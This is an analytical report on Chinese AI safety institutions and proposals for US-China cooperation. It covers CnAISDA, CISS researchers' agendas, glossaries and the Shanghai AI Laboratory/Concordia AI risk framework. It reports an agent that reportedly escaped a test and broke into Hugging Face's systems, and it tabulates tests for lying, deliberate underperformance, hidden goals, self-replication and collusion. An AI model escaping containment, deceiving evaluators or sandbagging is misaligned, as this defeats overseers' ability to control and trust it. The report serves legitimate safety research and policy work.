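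Fu also complained in Paris about US efforts to block China's technological progress. She described geopolitical interference as a third level of concern about AI safety, alongside the risks of using AI and of developing it further. She recommended joint research even though she said few people saw much promise in cooperation between China and the United States. She also defended open-source AI, disagreeing with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

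Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, chaired the launch event on 11 February. He said that CnAISDA would represent the Chinese side in talks with AI safety institutes around the world. His institute's account of the event listed bridging the AI divide among the event's aims but did not mention the six-point Initiative. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) led with the Initiative and called CnAISDA "semi-governmental". The organisers seem to have seen China's new counterpart to the AI safety institutes as the main news.

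### Members, leaders and name

CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- three state-backed laboratories, namely the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, namely the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and CAICT, short for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

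CCID's presence surprised Singer and colleagues, because it has done little on AI policy abroad. It mostly serves industry, for example by coordinating bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support, or may be there to speak for development among members who care more about safety.

In February 2025, the website listed ten experts but no director. The best known of them take extreme risks seriously. Yao said at WAIC in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI systems. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who directs the Beijing institute missing from the list of members, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. Fu was not on the website when Singer and colleagues wrote,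 but AI Frontiers later called her CnAISDA's main public spokesperson.

CnAISDA's Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network." Tsinghua CISS also put development first in the Chinese version of Fu's remarks, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), but put safety first in the English version. This supports the idea that the order depends on the audience, but the English name also varied for other reasons. DigiChina found an earlier website with the same Chinese name that put development first in English. Singer and colleagues suggest that "association" may have replaced "network" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

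### What CnAISDA can do

Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions. It did not test frontier models itself, although CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ran their own safety tests. It appeared to have no separate staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. The Initiative therefore depends on members choosing to commit their own staff and money, or on governments adopting it.

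The clearest change since then is that an official has publicly confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA. At WAIC in July 2025, CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety, the first at that level of the conference to focus explicitly on AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said there that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had confirmed this in public before. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the Commission might be the department behind CnAISDA, and Huo's appearance makes that somewhat more likely. Huo also called for international work on frontier safety research and standards, but announced no money for it.

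In October 2025, AI Frontiers still found no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website for CnAISDA, though this was a follow-up by the same three authors rather than an independent check. China sent a smaller delegation to the next global AI summit, held in India in February 2026, and made fewer announcements there than in Paris, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In July 2026, the Institute for AI International Governance still described CnAISDA as a collaborative network and listed the same eight institutions.

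### The company safety commitments

CnAISDA has also publicly supported the safety pledges that seventeen Chinese companies made in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with CAICT, launched them. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more transparent and do frontier safety research.

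Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw the coming Paris summit as a chance for US and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. The summit produced no concrete safety protocols, but on its sidelines MiniMax and 01.AI signed the international commitments from Seoul, which Zhipu AI had signed in 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* notes that companies in Seoul put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. The Chinese pledges are weaker here because a company can test a model thoroughly and still have no rule for when to hold it back.

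In July 2025, CAICT presented a revised version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at CnAISDA's session. The first five commitments stayed the same. Under a new seventh commitment, companies pledge to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It is the only commitment that directly concerns international cooperation.

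The drafters also rewrote the sixth commitment, on frontier research. In the original, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, companies promised to assess risks such as bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied AI, such as robots. The new version refers instead to the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI and AI Frontiers both saw slightly more attention to frontier risks overall. The new version does give more attention to misuse, but it omits "uncontrollable elements", the phrase that came closest to describing loss of control.

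The sources disagree about who signed the second time. Concordia AI found twenty-two names on the commitments' website, the original seventeen plus Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek and other important companies were absent from the second round. Both may be right if the website combines the two rounds. CnAISDA's members launched the July text in their own name, and the original seventeen may never have signed the changes. DeepSeek signed the original pledges, so its absence from the second round would not show that it had withdrawn from them.

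There is little evidence yet of what the pledges have changed. In early 2025, CAICT asked the companies for details such as the structure of their safety teams and the data they use for safety tests. The website then published short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any one company does. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

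### The July 2026 workshop

CnAISDA returned to shared testing on 18 July 2026, the day after Xi's speech at WAIC, with a closed evening workshop on evaluation, standards and critical infrastructure. More than seventy people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. Safety institutes from several of these countries had met without China in 2024, but the organisers did not say whether anyone from those institutes attended the workshop.

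Yao opened the workshop with three categories of risk from frontier AI, which the Institute for AI International Governance lists without defining:

- **Misuse** is the subject of point 2 of the Initiative.
- **Long-horizon loss of control** probably refers to AI agents that work through long tasks on their own and drift away from what their operators want, although "long-horizon" could also mean a danger in the distant future. The Initiative refers to catastrophic risks and to controllable AI, but never to loss of control by name.
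- **Cognitive erosion** presumably means that people who rely on AI lose some of their ability to think and judge for themselves. It is not in the Initiative at all, but it resembles the concern for human judgement in the Party journal essay published the day before Xi's speech.

Each category would need different research. Testers can measure misuse by checking whether a model gives dangerous help. To measure loss of control, they would have to watch an agent over a long task, preferably without the agent detecting the test. Cognitive erosion is a change in people, so researchers would have to follow users for months or years. An AI safety institute that tests models before release would have little to contribute to that research.

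Yao also said that trust would come from open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. An evaluation is reproducible if a second team can run the same test on the same model and get the same result. Reproducing evaluations is more practical than most of the Initiative, because two institutes could try it on an open-weight model without exchanging secrets. Yao described Tsinghua's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a maturity model for AI safety.

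The participants discussed mutual recognition of standards and the role of safety research institutions, but the organisers reported no agreement or joint test. Their account mentions critical infrastructure only in the title. Two months later, Xiao Qian of CISS, which co-hosted the workshop, made more detailed proposals on that subject.

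## Which topics does Tsinghua's CISS propose for China and the United States?

CISS writes mainly about relations between Beijing and Washington, so its researchers can be more specific than officials who draft texts for every UN member. They can leave out data centres and training courses for poorer countries, and assume that both sides have companies near the frontier. CISS also does research for the Chinese foreign, science and finance ministries, according to the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). But Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which summarises several CISS proposals, cautions that they do not reflect government policy, though they help shape the debate in China.

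### Xiao Qian's three headings

In her September 2026 article, Xiao groups possible topics by three kinds of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced AI systems, and systemic risks. She takes these categories from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio.

**Misuse by non-state actors** covers criminals, terrorists and others acting without a government. Xiao would start with cyberattacks and biological misuse. For cyberattacks, she suggests confidence-building measures to reduce incidents affecting critical infrastructure, in addition to the protected categories of infrastructure and the voluntary "negative lists". Against terrorists and organised crime, she suggests compatible watermarking and provenance technology, coordinated responses to deepfakes and disinformation, and joint work against AI-enabled fraud. A watermark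 is a signal hidden in AI-generated content, and provenance data record where a file came from. If the two countries' systems were compatible, an American platform could recognise a video made with a Chinese generator.

Xiao calls biological misuse a logical starting point but offers no measure against it. One possible measure is for developers in both countries to test whether their models help users make dangerous pathogens. The two governments could then compare the results without exchanging the test questions, which could be hazardous.

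Under **malfunction**, Xiao thinks the two countries could converge on evaluation methods, testing before deployment, incident reporting, risk classification and responsible release. This heading is the closest to Article 10 of the Action Plan, but Xiao is clearer that testing should come before release. She does not use the phrase "loss of control" here, though an agent that escapes its operators' control would clearly count as a malfunction. She cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models.

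Xiao also proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and exchange experience as models change. She does not specify its members or first task. A modest first task would be for each side to run the same published test on the same open-weight model. The scores would probably differ, because they depend on details such as how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. The group could spend its first meeting finding out why they differed. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* likewise suggests that a bilateral working group start with information sharing that demands little of either side and expand from there.

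**Systemic risks** come last. Xiao's topics are the protection of children, jobs and retraining, and education. She proposes no specific measures for them.

### Are the easiest topics the most useful?

Xiao's two reasons for her order do not fit together well. She calls misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, but she also expects systemic risks to be the least politically sensitive area and so the easiest place to show goodwill. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (March 2026), she had recommended topics with low political sensitivity and high public relevance, which would put child protection first.

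The argument for starting with misuse is that neither government wants a terrorist group to acquire a biological weapon, and neither can prevent it alone, because pathogens and open-weight models cross borders. Americans in the CISS–Brookings dialogue have similar worries. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discusses AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as shared concerns. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that official talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

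The two governments could agree to keep powerful models from non-state actors but disagree about how to do it. The most direct way is to restrict open-weight releases, which many leading Chinese developers depend on. Several of Xiao's cyber proposals also seem to be in the wrong category, because a criminal gang will not follow a voluntary negative list or respect protections for certain infrastructure. Only states would, so these measures would require Beijing and Washington to limit their own cyber operations, a far more sensitive subject than crime.

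The topics that are easiest to cooperate on are mostly not the ones where cooperation would reduce the most risk. Under systemic risks, for example, either government can set age limits for chatbots or pay for retraining on its own. The two could usefully compare studies of how chatbots affect children, but failing to cooperate on these topics would add little danger.

They could still help indirectly. Xiao wrote in March that Chinese diplomats commonly see trust as a precondition for cooperation, while Western diplomats expect to build it through rules and transparency. If she is right, a successful exchange on child safety might make Chinese officials more willing to discuss biological misuse. But officials could also spend years discussing schools and never get to frontier models.

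Malfunction may be the best topic to start with, because rivals could carry out the kind of reproducible testing that Andrew Yao favoured at the July workshop, and better tests would help with the most serious risks. Xiao thinks the two countries could converge on malfunction despite their rivalry, but she does not rank it above the other two topics.

### What would a negative list contain?

Xiao mentions negative lists in a single clause and gives no examples. The term is familiar in China from trade policy, where it means a list of industries that are closed or restricted to foreign investors, with all others left open. The format would suit rivals because each government could say what it rules out without revealing its current work.

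The four entries below are illustrations. The first two adapt proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, on human authority over attacks, and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, on protected infrastructure. Both took part in the CISS–Brookings dialogue, and The Straits Times reported their proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

- An AI system starts a cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategic infrastructure without a human decision.
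- An AI-enabled attack disrupts energy, financial or healthcare systems.
- Someone releases malicious software that uses a model to choose new targets, and has no way to stop it.
- An AI agent tampers with a software update that many civilian organisations install.

The simplest arrangement would be for both governments to publish the same list and for the joint technical working group to revise it every year. But the military and intelligence services that carry out cyber operations would have to follow it, and a civilian AI regulator in either country could not force them to. The list would therefore need approval from a much higher level than the working group.

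After a breach, the victim's engineers would probably find the intrusion first. They might infer from the speed and number of simultaneous actions that an AI system was involved, but they could not tell from their own records whether a person had approved the attack. They would therefore struggle to prove a breach of the first entry, which is arguably the most important one. A breach of the second would be much easier to see, since hospital staff would notice that their systems had failed. But human hackers who shut down a hospital do the same harm, so a list that covered only visible effects would hardly need to mention AI.

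Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that China and the United States cannot use the term to mean different levels of machine autonomy. The definition would help in writing the first entry, but it would not give the victim more evidence.

Espionage is another difficulty, because an intruder reading a power company's files can leave much the same traces as one preparing to shut it down. Neither government is likely to give up spying, so the list would presumably prohibit only disruption, and defenders would have to guess what an intruder intended.

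An accident like the one at Hugging Face would also test the list. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Washington could truthfully say it had not ordered an attack. Beijing could not demand a penalty, because the list would be voluntary. It would have agreed grounds for asking what had happened and whether the agent was still running, but it would need to know whom to ask.

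### Emergency contact points

Xiao's contact points are meant for that situation. She wants the two governments to be able to communicate about major AI safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large AI failures that affect critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Unlike the other four, a warning about a vulnerability could prevent an incident. Vulnerabilities may also be the hardest to share, since a government that finds a flaw in a rival's system may prefer to exploit it.

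Xiao proposes starting with contact points because, while the gap between expertise and authority remains, designating a few officials is quicker than creating a crisis centre, and the arrangement could become more formal later. She does not specify which agencies should designate the officials.

In the CISS collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing about military AI, proposes a short template for what the officials should tell each other. It would cover the time window, the affected sector, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, any signs of forgery, and the steps taken to contain the problem. He would limit the channel to establishing whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later.

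The template would work for civilian incidents too. Suppose an AI maintenance tool that runs on an American model starts disconnecting substations in a Chinese province. The Chinese contact could report the half hour in which it happened, that the cause was unknown, and that engineers had isolated the tool. The American contact could then ask the developer whether other customers had the same problem. If they did, an attack on China would look much less likely.

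A government that attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim the attack was an accident and gain time. The messages would therefore be most useful when the receiver could check part of them independently, as in the substation example.

Three weeks after Xiao's article, the two governments agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. There is no evidence that the article caused this. US officials had announced their plans before the leaders met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), and Xiao was not the only person to propose such a channel. Xiao's proposal does not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, and public statements in mid-November still did not specify either, according to EconoTimes'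 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### How Xiao's list changed in 2026

Xiao published two shorter lists in May 2026, around President Trump's visit to Beijing. *Beyond the AI Race* proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel scenario exercises, a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, and communication about incidents whose cause is uncertain. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* adds confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber stability. The table compares her lists from March, May and September.

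| Topic | March | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Information on failures and accidents; crisis channels | Communication channels | Emergency contact points |
| Testing and safety rules | Baseline principles for high-risk uses | Exchanges on evaluation | Evaluation, testing before deployment, release practices; working group |
| Misuse | Technical discussions | Cyber and biological risks as priorities | Protected infrastructure, negative lists, watermarking, fraud |
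| Scenario exercises | No | Yes | No |
| Terminology | No | Yes | No |
| Military AI | No | Yes | No |
| Children, jobs, education | No | No | Yes |

The September list is longer and much more useful to an official preparing a meeting, probably because it was written for a different audience. Both May articles appeared before the two governments announced their dialogue, and in them Xiao argued that they should hold one. By September the governments had agreed to talk, and she complained that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda, which left many of the items to Washington.

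The loss of scenario exercises is a pity. In a joint exercise, Chinese and American participants would work through the same imagined crisis together. In a parallel exercise, each side would do so at home and they would compare notes afterwards, which requires less trust. Xiao wanted the exercises to focus on system failures that one side might misinterpret. Before a real crisis, officials could use an exercise to find out whether their contact points answer at night, or whether both sides understand "contained" in the same way.

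In April 2025, Xiao argued that China and the United States should work together on capacity-building, AI for developing countries and the digital divide. These topics were much closer to the government's priorities than her 2026 lists, which include none of them. The narrow focus on safety is therefore fairly recent, at least in her articles for foreign readers.

### Sun Chenghao's non-military topics

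Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, goes back to some of those wider themes. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he begins with human control over nuclear weapons. But he thinks that mistrust and the difficulty of verification rule out much progress on military matters soon, and so he recommends exploring less sensitive areas as far as possible. He has four groups of non-military topics:

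- **Cross-border risks.** Sun wants the two countries to promote ways of assessing risks and sorting them into tiers that many other countries could accept. He names loss of control, poor interpretability, false model outputs, biological risks, terrorist use and deepfakes.
- **Economic and social effects.** These include unemployment, education reform, new skills and access to digital infrastructure.
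- **Global public goods.** Here the two countries would run pilot projects that use AI, for example to forecast disasters or the spread of infectious diseases, or to improve farming.
- **Ethics and law.** The questions include how to keep people in control of critical decisions and who is responsible when AI causes harm.

Only the first group, and parts of the fourth, would require AI safety research. A joint flood-forecasting project, for example, could save many lives without helping researchers test frontier models for deception. Sun supports such projects for political reasons. He thinks they would show what AI is good for and modestly improve a relationship dominated by technological competition. That is plausible, but the same could be said of a joint project on earthquakes or cancer.

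Sun describes Xiao's "malfunction" in more technical terms, naming loss of control and interpretability as shared problems. But he doesn't propose a working group, a test or a contact point, so his list is less practical than Xiao's. He also says he doesn't want a "G2", in which the two powers would settle global rules by themselves. This may explain why he keeps referring to the United Nations and to frameworks other countries could accept, while Xiao concentrates on what two governments could do.

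### Dong Ting on disinformation

Dong Ting, another CISS fellow, writes only about disinformation in her essay for the collection. She says China and the United States usually raise the subject to accuse each other, and she wants the two governments to treat it as a shared problem of verifying content in time. Someone can make a realistic fake video in minutes, but professional forensic verification takes days or weeks. A government may protest or retaliate before the video is shown to be fake.

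Dong's historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline the following year. The hotline settled none of their main disputes, but she credits it with giving leaders a few hours to think on several occasions.

Dong proposes three steps. The first is to add fast-moving information events to the existing crisis channels, so that the two sides have a few hours to consult before they respond politically to suspected AI-generated content. This also answers the objection that misinformation is mainly a matter for each country's own rules. If a fake video appears to show Chinese and American ships colliding, both governments need to know whether the collision happened, and each has information the other lacks. By Dong's figures, a few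 hours would be too short for a full forensic check but could be enough to ask the other navy where its ship was.

The second step is to make the two countries' provenance standards compatible, so that the source label on an image from one country can be read in the other. Xiao included this step in her list three months later. Compatible labels would help honest users and catch careless forgers. A competent forger would remove the label or use a tool that never adds one, so officials should not treat an unlabelled video as genuine.

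As a third step, Dong wants each country to publish more authoritative records in machine-readable form. She expects future influence operations to target language models as well as people, because a model may later repeat low-quality material from the internet as background facts. Publishing such records is sensible for trade statistics or treaty texts. On Taiwan, however, each government would publish its own position as the authoritative one, and a model might reflect whichever government published more. Either country could also take this step without the other's cooperation.

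### Older lists and the glossaries

CISS's earlier work with Brookings was mostly about military AI. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) describes two working groups, one on terminology and one on scenarios for military AI. By February 2023, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two sides had jointly interpreted 25. The first six terms they discussed in Munich a year later included weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems and lethality.

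The experts moved on to wider risks in February 2025, again in Munich. They proposed 20 risk-related terms and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The two sides publish their own definitions in parallel glossaries. Dong told China Daily that the purpose was partly to find out where and why the two sides perceive risk differently.

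Some definitions would have practical consequences. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American experts have since expanded, defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. If the two governments reserved their contact points for such catastrophes, they would almost never use them.

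The American and Chinese definitions of "loss of control", for example, differ in a way that a translator would miss. The American experts define it as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for instance because the system deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese definition comes from Li Qiang, a law professor in the CISS terminology group, who found no established one in Chinese writing on AI. His definition, in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), covers the American case but also includes any system that "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives". Read literally, that could include an ordinary software fault.

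Li then adds loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, a category from China's domestic AI Safety Governance Framework. If a terrorist learned from a chatbot how to make a pathogen, the Chinese glossary would class it as loss of control. Most English-speaking specialists would call it misuse, and so would Xiao under her September headings. An American official who received a Chinese alert about "loss of control" might look for a runaway agent when the problem was a model that had answered a dangerous question.

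## What do Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI offer for joint technical work?

Researchers can get around a disputed term by publishing a test. The Chinese and American glossaries define "loss of control" differently, but both definitions would cover an AI agent that copies itself onto other machines without permission. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for this behavior. Foreign researchers can read what the laboratory counted as a copy and build a similar test, whichever glossary they prefer.

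The laboratory and Concordia AI mostly offer published methods, which they apply to well-known models and leave for others to use. AI45Lab's *Publications*, a web page of the laboratory's safety researchers, lists three documents from this work: a framework for managing frontier risks, a technical report that applies it, and a later safety report with interactive charts and advice on deployment.

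An explicit list of research areas is harder to find under either organisation's name. The closest is a joint document, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which sets out global priorities for AI safety research in connection with an international meeting of scientists in May 2026. Its steering committee of fourteen included Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, but the contributors took part as individuals. Concordia AI also had a contributor to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), alongside researchers from Oxford, MIT and Stanford. Because Western scientists helped write both texts, a foreign institute could use either as an agenda straight away, but they are weak evidence of what the two Chinese organisations would prioritise.

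### The joint framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at WAIC in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. Concordia AI presents it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, who would work through six stages: identify the risks, set thresholds, analyse the model, judge how serious the risks are, reduce them, and decide who is responsible for each step.

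The framework covers four broad categories of risk: misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Most of these risks would be familiar to Western developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most companies' own safety frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and several companies added sections in 2025 on topics including harmful manipulation.

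A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line gives early warning of it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the technical report that applies version 1.0, uses concrete scenarios that could lead to a red-line outcome as its yellow lines. The researchers consider three things when writing each scenario. The deployment environment is where the model runs and under what controls. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the scenario to happen.

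The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones, each with its own response. In version 2.0, the yellow-zone measures include identity checks on users, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where it runs. A developer loses all of these once people can download the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the responses to open-weight models. Concordia AI produced this companion in November 2026 with Z.AI, the Beijing developer also known as Zhipu AI.

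| Zone | Model that the developer hosts | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or use through the developer's service while it evaluates a release of the weights |
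| Red | Suspension of development or deployment until the risk falls | Suspension of release; if the weights are already public, countermeasures by hosting platforms and others |

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can supervise them all. Their advice on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools, favors less caution. For a model well below the best closed models, they recommend only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry. But closed models keep improving, so a capability that called for caution one year could be well below the frontier the next and still be just as dangerous. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, and they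 want developers to review the thresholds from time to time.

Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control and systemic risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse. They say they will add both categories if future evidence supports doing so. The omission is debatable, because a developer can switch off a misbehaving agent on its own servers but not on someone else's, and Tse and colleagues stress that nobody can recall downloaded weights.

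The companion text assigns no specific task to foreign governments. Tse and colleagues invite researchers, developers, policymakers and civil society everywhere to build on it. This makes it easy to accept, since a laboratory in London or Nairobi could adopt the zones immediately without a treaty, but it also makes adoption voluntary.

### A biological risk from threat to response

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at biology and wants to release the weights.

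The threat might be a small group that has a motive and some laboratory equipment, but whose experiments keep failing. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor by skill and resources: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer. These actors can help each other. For example, a professional team could strip the safeguards out of the model and upload the altered version, and the small group would only have to download it.

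To set a threshold, the company starts from the outcome it wants to prevent. For example, the red line could be an attack by a group using a pathogen it could not have made without AI. The yellow line would come earlier, perhaps when a model can find the mistakes in a failed experiment about as well as an experienced biologist. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for this skill by asking models to find errors in laboratory procedures. It also measures what the models know about dangerous biology and whether they refuse to share it.

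Refusals are weak protection for an open-weight model because, as Tse and colleagues note, attackers can often remove them with a few steps of fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. They therefore consider it necessary for testers to fine-tune the model for misuse before release and measure what it can do then. The testers would also compare it with existing models and tools to see how much the release would add.

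The response depends on the result. In the yellow zone, the company could let vetted researchers examine the model first, or offer it only through its own service. For its next model, it could remove hazardous biology from the training data. Tse and colleagues regard this as one of the most durable defences because fine-tuning cannot easily restore what a model never learned, though a user could still paste a dangerous paper into the conversation. In the red zone, the company would suspend the release. If it discovered the problem only after release, the remaining defences would lie outside the model, such as DNA synthesis companies checking what their customers order.

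Tse and colleagues count such defences as societal resilience, which they consider alongside environment, threat and capability. A model crosses their threshold when the danger from those three exceeds what society can absorb. They recommend judging all four together instead of testing each separately, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

Resilience also makes the threshold an international matter, though Tse and colleagues do not pursue this point. They write that the same capability can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the society that receives it. People in every country can download open weights, including countries where nobody checks DNA orders. A company that took the rule seriously would have to consider the least protected countries, or governments would have to help those countries improve their checks, which would be capacity-building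 with a direct effect on safety.

### The laboratory's tests of 18 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report covers 18 language models available by 10 July of that year. Nine come from American developers, eight from Chinese developers and one from a French developer. Thirteen have open weights. The researchers deliberately included older and newer versions of the same models, small and large models, and standard and reasoning models, the latter of which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

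| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Getting into servers to find a hidden text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in biological procedures; hazardous knowledge and refusal to share it | Most models possibly in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
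| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming in tests on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a set goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating to defraud people | No zone assigned |

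No model crossed a red line. Shanghai AI Lab did not assign a zone for collusion because it considers this a systemic risk, which depends on more than the capability of one model. Safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually fell with newly released models, so developers were not making their models safer in these areas as they made them more capable.

One team ran the same tests on Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude, which is a strength for joint work because officials in Beijing and Washington can each suspect the other side's companies of carelessness. More than two thirds of the models tested are open-weight, and these would also suit the reproducible testing that Andrew Yao favoured at the July 2026 workshop.

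The findings have several limits. The researchers wrote that all recent frontier models were in the green and yellow zones, but the models they tested from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) were not those companies' strongest at the time. Deliberate underperformance, one of the behaviours in the table, could also distort every other test by making a model look safer than it is. The biology result is inconclusive, because the researchers said that a firmer claim would need more detailed study of the threats.

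The next edition, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), dated 15 February, did not follow this up. It covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. The laboratory made its work in the remaining areas harder or more specific. It introduced more complex cyber scenarios and measured how well newly released models persuade other models. In the area of uncontrolled AI research, it studied "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools.

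The 2026 edition also includes measures against these risks that the researchers say they tested, which the earlier abstract did not mention. These could matter more for cooperation than another round of scores, because a foreign developer can use a working countermeasure to address a problem that a test only identifies.

### Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law

The laboratory's research follows what Zhou calls the AI-45° Law, the idea that safety should advance at the same rate as capability. He presented it at WAIC in July 2024. The name refers to a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability, which rises equally on both axes. According to Concordia AI (2024), Wang Yingchun of the laboratory's governance research centre described the aim as a ratio of roughly one to one.

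The law states a goal rather than a scientific regularity. Its ratio cannot be exact because capability and safety have no common unit. If a model's score on a mathematics exam doubles, no one can say how much safer it ought to become. Researchers in different countries would have to agree on how to measure safety before they could use the law together, which is a good argument for shared tests. The laboratory's zones are a rough substitute for an agreed measure. By that measure, the falling safety scores in the 2025 report mean that developers were dropping below Zhou's line.

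Other speakers at Concordia AI's 2024 forum preferred to measure the balance in effort or money. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua, suggested devoting 10 per cent of AI research and development to safety and security. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. Governments could compare these shares much more easily than safety itself, but a company could spend a third of its budget on safety and still not solve the problem.

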